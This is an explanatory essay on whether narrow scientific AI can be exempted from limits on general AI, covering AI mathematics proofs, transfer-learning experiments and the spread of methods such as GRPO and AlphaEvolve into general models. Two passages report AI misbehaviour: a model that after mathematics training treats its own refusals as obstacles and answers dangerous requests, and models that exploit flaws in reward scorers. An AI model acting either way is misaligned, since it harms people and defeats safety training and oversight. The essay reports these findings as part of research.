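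Even a Lean proof needs human checking, because the computer may have verified a different statement from the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

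Newer results have had somewhat more scrutiny. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they didn't fully understand the unpublished 1,147-page written proof. The physicist Edward Witten calls the result a very important milestone. The proof builds on techniques from the 1980s. The remaining half of the problem has no such groundwork, and Witten guesses that it is still "pretty far off".

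On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. Three independent checking programs have accepted Anthropic's Lean proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), though mathematicians have not yet documented a full check. Because two companies produced proofs, the progress is less likely to depend on one unusual model.

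These results would be impressive even if some contained errors. But they don't show that general models beat specialised ones at mathematics, because OpenAI didn't give a specialised theorem prover the same problems and computing budget. We also can't tell from the term "frontier model" how much of the model's training was on mathematics. And mathematics suits language models unusually well, since people write it down as text and computers can check much of it.

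The evidence from biology is thinner. Anthropic announced in September that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The agents started from five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says an experienced scientist could need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

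Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern and what it might mean. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times, whose article The Irish Times reprinted, that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They had shared unpublished drafts and findings with Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them in training. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. There is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work, though Mestre finds the resemblance striking.

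A similar dispute followed *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

These disputes matter a great deal for scientific credit but somewhat less for the exemption. A model that combines other people's ideas into a new proof is still useful to mathematicians. Mestre, who doubts that Claude made the discovery independently, had used Anthropic's models for three years to write code and draft papers, and says he "completely switched" his way of doing science. His account is decent evidence that general models help biologists, but not that they can replace biologists or specialised models.

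Specialised models still have a clear advantage in some kinds of work. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures, which written descriptions can't easily replace. Neither the proofs nor the enzyme search tested a language model at AlphaFold's task. A general agent that writes software could also run AlphaFold as one of its programs. An exemption that covered AlphaFold but not the agent would leave scientists to do the agent's work themselves.

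Supporters of the exemption can answer that general models lead in mathematics because companies have spent their money on them. Nobody has spent a frontier model's budget on the specialised models Millidge wants, so the recent results don't refute him. Aguirre's claim that we would lose "surprisingly little" by sticking to tools has become harder to defend for mathematics since he made it in March 2025. But people who argue against delay usually cite medical benefits, and an enzyme system with no known function doesn't show that curing diseases requires general AI.

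One of the new results raises a different problem for Millidge. On 24 November, OpenAI published a claimed proof about the fastest possible way to multiply matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying them is much of the work of training an AI model. The school method needs about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* tables. OpenAI says the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, that would cut the number of operations by a factor of 1,000 if the two methods had the same overhead, which is unlikely. Root.cz notes that the practical value depends on how efficiently the method runs on real hardware. If it runs well, a theorem prover that does only mathematics, and that Millidge would exempt as harmless, could make general AI cheaper to train.

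## Whether training in one science produces general ability

Millidge expects a model trained intensively on biology to stay poor at AI research, because he thinks skill in one field carries over only weakly to others. Researchers have tested such transfer mostly with mathematics, where software can check the answers. How much skill transfers depends heavily on what a model can do before the training starts. The simplest experiments use networks that start with no skills.

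### Why a strong narrow model may need broad training

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) looked for obstacles to building systems that are both narrow and good. Tegmark has an interest in the answer because he wants governments to allow tool AI. They used an artificial task in which a small network must determine whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s at certain positions. The network is not given the positions and must learn them from examples labeled with the right answers.

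In the main experiment, a network learned four simple tasks, each of which was to tell whether four positions in a string of bits held an odd or even number of ones. A combined task asked the same about all 16 positions, and extra bits at the start of the string showed which task to do. A network that can do the simple tasks has most of what it needs for the combined one. For example, if the numbers of ones in the four groups are 1, 2, 3 and 1, the simple answers are odd, even, odd and odd. Three odd groups make an odd total, in this case 7. Without the simple tasks, the combined task is extremely hard to learn, because even a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions does no better than guessing.

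Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone, and none learned it. They attribute this to the first layer of neurons learning the simple tasks and the next layer combining the answers. As would be expected if this is right, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the combined task, and they took much longer.

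The paper calls the task fairly contrived and points out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a vast body of text. Its "broad" data also wasn't very broad, since it contained only the components of the harder skill. Similarly, a drug-design model might have to learn some chemistry and cell biology first, but it wouldn't need Roman history. Some sciences, however, have very general components. If a model has to read papers, one component is language, and learning language means learning a great deal else.

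A developer could also start with a general network and cut it down. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To check, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of these odd-or-even tasks, then pruned them by removing the neurons that mattered least to one family. Pruning quickly damaged the skill they wanted to keep, though a little more training restored it. In many networks, however, a little more training could also restore part of the unwanted skill, because the two skills shared neurons. They did better when they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. They could then prune further, and more training did not bring back the unwanted skill.

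Other tests compared pruning with distillation, in which a small new network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. One test used a network that recognised handwritten digits to make a smaller one for even digits only. At a given size, pruning reached 97% accuracy with less training data than distillation, and only pruning did so reliably with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Another test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. Pruning it and retraining it to predict Python code also took less data than distillation or training from scratch. The comparison leaves out the resources used to train Llama in the first place, so it applies to developers who already have a general model.

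After retraining, a language model pruned at random did about as well on Python as one that had lost the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that the method could find. The pruned models were tested only on Python and may have kept other abilities, so a small model cut from a general one isn't necessarily narrow.

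A developer who wants a strong narrow model may therefore do best to begin with a general one, as Michaud and colleagues note most developers of specialised models do. A law that bans new general models and exempts only specialised ones would force scientists to keep building on old general models. Also exempting general models built as a first step towards specialised ones would undo much of the ban.

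Michaud and colleagues leave open what a language model's abilities consist of, and the seriousness of this problem depends on the answer. If the abilities are a large collection of separate skills, engineers should in principle be able to extract the few that a science needs. If they come from a single general way of solving problems, it may be difficult to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

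### Mathematics training and other skills

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on mathematics alone and then tested it on other subjects. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text but had no post-training. One copy was trained on worked solutions to about 47,000 problems. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. Another copy was trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems. It wrote its own solutions, and the only feedback was whether the answer was correct.

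The table gives the scores in per cent. The mathematics score is an average of four tests.

| Test | Before training | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
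| Questions about a passage, in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies got much better at mathematics and at science questions, which neither was trained on. The copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved on every other test, though only slightly on instruction-following. The copy trained on worked examples got worse at programming and healthcare questions, and much worse on the last four tests, which need little reasoning.

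The planning scores look suspicious because the questions were multiple-choice and the untrained model's 10.7% is probably worse than guessing. It may often have failed to answer in the required form, and some of the huge improvement could come from fixing that. The average of the other three reasoning tests (science, programming and healthcare) rises from 36.6 to only 37.5 with worked examples, but to 46.2 with reinforcement learning, which is still substantial transfer from training on mathematics alone.

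Huan and colleagues think worked examples do more damage than reinforcement learning because they change the model more. A model has to adjust more to imitate someone else's writing than to improve on its own answers. The researchers asked a copy trained each way to write a resignation email, then counted the words and word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently. There were 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after worked examples. The 158 included "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for checking a proof but less useful in a resignation email.

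The researchers found a similar pattern in models that other developers had trained. They compared these models by dividing each one's average relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine listed models trained on worked examples scored below zero. Of the six trained by reinforcement learning, only DAPO-Qwen-32B did. The models differed in size, data and starting point, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

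### Longer training and different starting models

The contrast between the two methods has since become less clear. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same Qwen model on about 20,000 worked solutions in mathematics. After one pass through the data, they also found little transfer and some losses. But after eight passes, many of the scores that had dropped were above their starting level. Scores had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate-level science, from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 64.2% to 68.9% in instruction-following. Huan and colleagues had made only one and a half passes, so they may have stopped too early.

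Ren and colleagues also trained the model on programming alone, which raised its score on a mathematics competition from 14.7% to 60.3%. Training on mathematics itself raised it to 66.0%. When they trained the model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, its science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0%.

A number game can't teach chemistry, so the model must already have known the science it needed. It seems to have learned a way of working from the game, including trying something, checking it and going back if it failed. When the researchers removed this exploration from the mathematics solutions and left only the final versions, the science score reached just 48.3%. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites related work in which models trained only on the shortest correct paths never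 learned to backtrack.

Transfer also depended on the quality of the examples and the strength of the model. Training on short human-written solutions, some with missing steps, cut the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same solutions that helped the larger one, and tended to copy their length without becoming more accurate. This suggests that transfer may not stay small as models grow, although the evidence covers only four sizes of one model family.

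Some of the transfer was harmful. After the mathematics training, the 14-billion-parameter model became more likely to answer dangerous requests. In 67.3% of its responses to such requests, up from 6.3%, its reasoning included a justification for answering, such as that the request was for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat its own refusal as another obstacle to work around.

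They also compared training on worked examples with reinforcement learning for the same number of updates, and training on worked examples gave better results on all five reasoning tests. The two methods didn't use equal amounts of computation, so this doesn't settle which is better. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, likewise found that training on worked examples from a suitable mix of sources could match or beat reinforcement learning outside the training field.

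*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that transfer is reliable. Its experiments used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base again and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on essentially the same mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had used. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve its performance in every area.

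Their explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers. In a simplified mathematical version, the model keeps the strategies that its training problems favour, drops the others, and preserves its old preferences among those it keeps. Let *S* be the strategies it keeps, *M* the strategies that work on a new problem, and *P* the model's probabilities before training. The chance that it now picks a working strategy is

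*P*(*S* ∩ *M*) / *P*(*S*).

Suppose a model tries strategy A on a chemistry problem 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and mathematics training leaves only A and B. If only A works, the chance of using it rises from 50% to 62.5%. If only C works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and make the model fail at another, and the gains depend on the model's habits before training.

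Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, though it might have appeared with more attempts. Most of the change seems to be a shift towards approaches the model could already use.

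Much of the evidence for strong transfer comes from Qwen models. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports strong transfer from reinforcement learning on each of five datasets, and *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that mathematics training helped with logic and programming. Both papers used small Qwen models. Ren and colleagues, however, found late gains in several other model families, including in a larger Gemma model. By contrast, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes the gains outside mathematics as limited, even with reinforcement learning.

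Very few of these experiments trained a model on science itself. One that did, *When Domains Interact* (2026), compares reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. All four kinds of training improved the model's performance in mathematics. Its performance in science improved somewhat with training on other subjects, but its performance in logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the model was trained on them directly. The benefits of training on science therefore transferred mainly to mathematics.

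### A genome model that learns from examples

All of these language models were trained on a huge range of text before the mathematics problems, so a model trained only on scientific data is a better test of whether narrow training can create general ability. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, Evo2, in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*. Evo2 was trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, which have only four letters (A, T, C and G), and its training data included no human language.

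Language models can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in their input, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some attribute it to special features of human language. To test whether Evo2 could do it too, Breslow and colleagues wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight 0s and 1s into another. For example, one rule swaps every 0 and 1 and then sets the first four digits to 0, so 01011100 becomes 00000011.

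The researchers wrote strings of 0s and 1s as DNA, using two randomly chosen letters for the digits. They gave Evo2 between 1 and 128 examples of a rule and tested whether it could apply the rule to a new string. They gave Qwen3 language models the same problems, with random digits in place of DNA letters. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo2 got more than 40% of the answers exactly right, and the largest Qwen3 model got close to 35%. Both Evo2 and Qwen3 did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer.

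Evo2's lead over Qwen is weak evidence that Evo2 learns better, because Qwen's training data rarely included long sequences of a few repeated digits, while Evo2 was trained entirely on long sequences made up of only four letters. When the researchers used ordinary 0s and 1s, Qwen's scores rose sharply, probably because its training text included such exercises. Breslow and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and don't claim that Evo2 is the better learner.

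Evo2's performance on these bit strings is still surprising for a DNA model, but it falls far short of general ability. There are only 256 possible strings of eight bits, so 128 examples cover half of them. Evo2 also can't read instructions and can only produce DNA letters. Making it bigger may not help much, since the version with 40 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 7 billion.

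Evo2, a DNA model, is large for a narrow system. Breslow and colleagues put the training compute of its largest version at 2.25e24 FLOP, compared with about 3.2e24 for Qwen3-14B. Evo2's figure is more than 200 times AlphaFold's and nearly a quarter of Aguirre's lower figure for the leading general models of early 2025. Evo2 also meets part of Aguirre's test for generality, because it can learn a task that nobody trained it for. A regulator who applied that part literally could treat Evo2 as general.

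### Weak transfer in three types of model

Millidge's premise is most plausible for models trained from scratch on scientific data. AlphaFold and Evo2 lack the inputs and outputs needed for AI research, and the one general-looking skill that Breslow and colleagues found in Evo2 is very limited. This evidence comes from few models, and a future model trained on a mixture of DNA, laboratory records and computer code might behave differently. For now, though, the bigger risk is that these models won't be good enough at the science. If the results of Michaud and colleagues' experiments apply here, models may be unable to learn some scientific skills without broader training.

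The premise is less reassuring when developers further train a language model on worked examples from a science. Such a model may already write software and know a good deal about machine learning, so it can be useful for AI research even if nothing transfers from the new training. The training may weaken the model's other abilities, as Huan and colleagues found, but more passes through better examples may strengthen them. None of these experiments trained models on scientific papers or laboratory data. Learning facts about proteins may well transfer less than learning to check one's work, because the facts are of little use elsewhere.

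Reinforcement learning on science problems fits the premise worst, since it rewards a language model for reasoning its way to an answer. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, mathematics practice raised the score by 11 points in programming, the tested skill closest to AI research. Transfer of that size doesn't turn a model into an AI researcher, and Cheng and colleagues show that transfer can also be negative. But Millidge's argument depends on it being very unlikely that a biology model will become good at AI research, and nobody can say that about a training method whose side effects differ so much from one model to the next.

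He can reasonably reply that most of these experiments began with models that had no post-training, so any kind of practice could bring out a lot of unused ability. A frontier model that has already practiced reasoning extensively may have much less to gain from training in biology. Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, responded differently from Qwen, and this is at least consistent with his reply.

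The experiments are also tiny compared with the model Millidge has in mind, which would get a whole frontier budget for biology. Cheng and colleagues extended their training to nearly twice the computation and compared the new scores with predictions from the earlier part of the run. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. Predicting what a model would learn from thousands of times more training on biology would be harder still.

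## Mathematics and discovery systems whose methods entered general models

A science model can speed up general AI even if it is useless outside its field, because other developers can copy its training method. Most documented examples come from mathematics and the search for faster algorithms. Critics of an exemption could cite four of them, but the evidence is strong for some and weak for others.

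### DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1

In February 2024, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a small language model for mathematics. Its researchers wanted an open model that came close to GPT-4 in the subject (Shao, Wang and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath*, 2024). They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on program code, and trained it on another 500 billion tokens (words and word fragments), 56% of them from web pages about mathematics. Then they trained it on worked solutions, and finally used reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions.

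The usual algorithm for that last step, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), rewards a model for doing better than expected, so a right answer to an easy question earns little reward. PPO trains another network, the value model, to predict the score. The value model is typically about as large as the language model and takes up memory and computing power. It is also hard to train, because the score usually arrives only at the end of an answer, but the value model has to predict it from every point in the answer.

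Shao and colleagues got rid of the value model. In their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and the average score of those answers serves as the expectation. If answer *i* gets the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the words of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy.

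Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three of the four answers were right, each right one would get only about +0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

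With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%. The model produced right answers more consistently but didn't seem to learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before. When it had many attempts at a question, it was no more likely than before to get at least one of them right. This fits the later finding by Cheng and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model tends to use.

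DeepSeekMath also improved on some general tests, but the gains came from training on the mathematical web pages, before the team used GRPO. The base model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 49.1% for the finished code model. It also scored higher on a set of reasoning problems (59.5% against 55.2%), but lower on two programming tests (40.9% against 43.2%, and 52.6% against 60.4%). The lower programming scores are partly due to the choice of comparison, because Shao and colleagues had started from an earlier snapshot of the code model. That snapshot scored 40.2% and 52.6% on the same two tests, so their training left its programming ability roughly unchanged.

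The 500 billion tokens included ordinary text and code, so the gains may not all have come from mathematics. A smaller experiment better isolates its effect. Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of mathematics alone. Its MMLU score rose from 24.5%, about what guessing would give, to 32.3%. The reasoning score rose from 28.1% to 32.5%, and the programming score hardly changed. Another copy, trained on 400 billion tokens of general text, reached only 25.9% on MMLU. Some MMLU questions are about mathematics and science, which would account for part of the difference.

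Training on research papers had no such benefit. Shao and colleagues trained two models on collections made up mostly or entirely of scientific papers, and neither got notably better at mathematics. The larger model's score on the science and engineering part of MMLU fell from 38.1% to about 35%. They warn that papers might help bigger models or be useful when mixed with other data, but the result is some evidence for Millidge's view that a model can train on a great deal of science without getting better at much else.

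Eleven months later, in January 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model with 671 billion parameters, nearly 100 times as many as DeepSeekMath. Unlike DeepSeekMath's training, theirs used no worked solutions and no trained reward model to score answers. For mathematics, software compared the final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Other questions covered programming, science and logic, and the model also earned a reward for using the required answer format.

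In 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its own work without being shown how. These gains reflect reinforcement learning as a whole rather than the particular algorithm, since Guo and colleagues didn't train a second model of that size with PPO for comparison.

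DeepSeek-R1, the version for the public, went through several more rounds of training. The last round used GRPO, an algorithm from a mathematics project, to train the chatbot on everyday requests as well as reasoning problems, with reward models scoring how helpful and harmless its responses were. In that round, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of how well a model handles users' requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3.

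At least eight of the eleven people who wrote the DeepSeekMath paper are also among R1's 18 core contributors. One of them, Junxiao Song, proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. This overlap makes GRPO the best-documented case of method spillover, the reuse in general AI of a technique from a narrow field.

DeepSeekMath itself wasn't narrow, though. It could write code and answer questions about dozens of subjects. A strict exemption for narrow systems would have excluded it, but an exemption for "AI for mathematics" would have let the project go ahead. Even the strict exemption might not have prevented the invention of GRPO, since the algorithm needs only several answers to a question and a score for each. Researchers could have developed it on a model that writes only formal proofs.

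### OpenAI's step-by-step checking

OpenAI's work is harder to trace because the company publishes less about how it trains its models. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to mark steps in solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong, and used about 800,000 of these labels to train a model that scored each step. When this model chose the best of many attempted solutions to each problem, its choice was right for 78% of a sample of MATH problems. Scoring steps should help because a wrong final answer doesn't show where the mistake was.

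In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a general model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI lists Lightman among o1's foundational contributors, so a connection to the earlier mathematics work is likely. But OpenAI hasn't described the training in enough detail to show whether it used step-by-step scores, another technique from the same project, or only the experience of the people involved.

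DeepSeek's papers show that such a technique can also fail to spread. Shao and colleagues found that scoring each step worked better than scoring only the final answer when they trained DeepSeekMath, the company's mathematics model. They also noted that about 20% of the labels in OpenAI's published data were wrong. A year later, when training DeepSeek's general model, Guo and colleagues decided against trained reward models for reasoning problems, whether these scored steps or final answers, because in large-scale training the language model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

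### AlphaProof and Gemini Deep Think

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried two systems on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes both. AlphaProof proves statements in Lean, so a computer can check them. It combines a language model with the reinforcement learning of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof learned in four steps:

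1. A version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each one.
3. Lean checked what it found.
4. Each verified proof became training material, which prepared AlphaProof for harder problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Its language model suggests additions to a diagram, such as an extra point, and a separate program uses fixed rules to work out what follows from them. It could solve 83% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the original AlphaGeometry.

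Together, the two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, a general model did better. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a version of Gemini solved five problems and scored 35 points. It both read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5 hours that human competitors get. Google planned to give a version of the model to mathematicians and other testers, then to paying subscribers.

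Gemini was a general model from the start, so this is not a case of AlphaProof, a narrow system, turning into a general one. In 2024, AlphaProof used Gemini for its translations and AlphaGeometry 2 used it as the basis of its language model, so the documented borrowing that year went from general AI to the narrow systems.

The easiest link to trace is the people who built the systems. Google DeepMind credits eight people with developing AlphaGeometry 2 under Thang Luong, and all eight are among the leads and key contributors to the 2025 effort, which Luong also led. Edward Lockhart, who co-led the 2025 effort, had worked on AlphaProof, as had at least four of the key contributors. They would have brought a good sense of which approaches to mathematics work, which is useful even if they reused none of their code.

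The link is weaker for data and methods. Luong and Lockhart write that they trained Gemini with new reinforcement-learning techniques that can use more "theorem-proving data", but they don't say where the data came from. AlphaProof had produced many verified proofs that might have been useful, but the phrase could also mean proofs in ordinary language. Even the base model is unclear. 9to5Google (2025) noticed that in May Google had named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model underlying Deep Think, but by July it wrote only of an "advanced" Gemini.

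In 2024, Google DeepMind also tested a third system on the same Olympiad problems as AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. This system was built on Gemini and worked entirely in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reported "great promise" but gave no score. The 2025 model resembles this predecessor far more than it resembles AlphaProof. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry remained separate formal systems, and Luong and Lockhart say that work on them continues.

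### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

The standard method for multiplying two 2-by-2 tables of numbers takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his trick repeatedly saves a lot of work on large tables. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, used reinforcement learning to search for more shortcuts of this kind. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls it a "specialist" because its designers had tailored it to a single type of mathematical problem.

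The same lectures call AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, more of a "generalist". *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery. The user supplies a program that scores solutions, for example by measuring how fast code runs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. The user's program scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. This works for any problem whose solution someone can write as a program and score automatically.

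Like AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve searches for fast algorithms and relies on automatic scoring. The main difference is that it uses Gemini, a general model, for work that once needed a specialised network. AlphaEvolve is more similar to FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that also had a language model write and improve programs.

The work then helped speed up the general model's own training. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications in one of Gemini's kernels, the low-level routines that run on the chips. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve reduced the time engineers spend on such improvements from weeks to days.

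The two percentages are consistent if the kernel takes up about a twentieth of Gemini's training time. Making it 23% faster saves about 19% of that twentieth, or about 1% of the total. Even eliminating the kernel's running time entirely could save only about 5%. A 1% saving is too small to change what anyone can build, though ten savings of that size would cut training time by nearly 10%. The figures come from Google and have not been independently measured.

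Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips, and that the next generation of chips will include a circuit the system proposed. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The follow-up gives no new figure for Gemini's training.

AlphaEvolve has reportedly helped with narrow science. It improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. With AlphaEvolve, a model for managing electricity grids went from finding workable solutions 14% of the time to over 88%. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its models of the forces between atoms about fourfold in both training and use.

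The tool has since become a commercial product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and according to an update to their post, general release followed in July 2026. Google Cloud says the tool's users include Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which uses it to generate code for scientific supercomputers.

AlphaEvolve is therefore an awkward case for an exemption. A clause protecting "AI for scientific discovery" would fit Novikov and colleagues' description of the agent almost word for word, but Google DeepMind itself calls it increasingly "general-purpose". A regulator could exempt it for DNA sequencing and forbid it for training language models, but the agent is the same in both cases, and the difference is in the scoring program that the user writes.

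### Systems that stayed narrow

AlphaFold has stayed narrow through years of development. AlphaFold 3 still predicts only molecular structures, and no well-known language model relies on a technique from AlphaFold.

Weather models have a similar history. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours ago to predict the next six hours. It then feeds its predictions back in to extend the forecast to ten days. GenCast, from 2024, produces many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. Like AlphaFold 3, it uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators. Both models forecast the weather very well but can't do anything else.

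AlphaFold's and GraphCast's methods are harder to transfer to general models because each is built around one kind of data. AlphaFold keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in a protein, and GraphCast runs its calculations on a mesh that covers the globe, neither of which is useful in a chatbot. GRPO, by contrast, does not depend on the subject of a question, and AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solutions its user can score.

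These few cases suggest that methods are most likely to spread when scientists work with language models and check the results automatically. If that holds up, an exemption could cover protein and weather models at little risk and treat AI for mathematics more cautiously. That caution would be a real drawback for Millidge, who regards theorem provers as harmless. Some projects would also fall between the two groups, such as a language model that reads protein data and writes code to analyse it.

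These cases can't show how common spillover is. People remember DeepSeekMath because GRPO became famous, and nobody keeps a list of the techniques from science papers that general laboratories read about and ignored. The lack of known examples from AlphaFold also doesn't prove that there are none, since companies such as OpenAI don't publish most of what they do.

### What an inspector would have found

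In the table, the routes are those by which narrow scientific AI can widen into general AI.

| Work in mathematics or science | What reached general models | Strength of the evidence | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO, in DeepSeek-R1 | Strong: same algorithm and largely the same people | Reuse of a method |
| OpenAI's step-by-step checking | People, and possibly methods, in o1 | Moderate for people, weak for methods | Probably reuse of a method |
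| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | People, and possibly data, in Gemini Deep Think | Strong for people, weak for data | Reuse of a method at most |
| AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve | Faster code for training Gemini | Fairly strong, but only from the developer | Reuse of results, and possibly a loosely read exemption |
| AlphaFold and weather models | Nothing well documented | Weak, because companies keep methods secret | None known |

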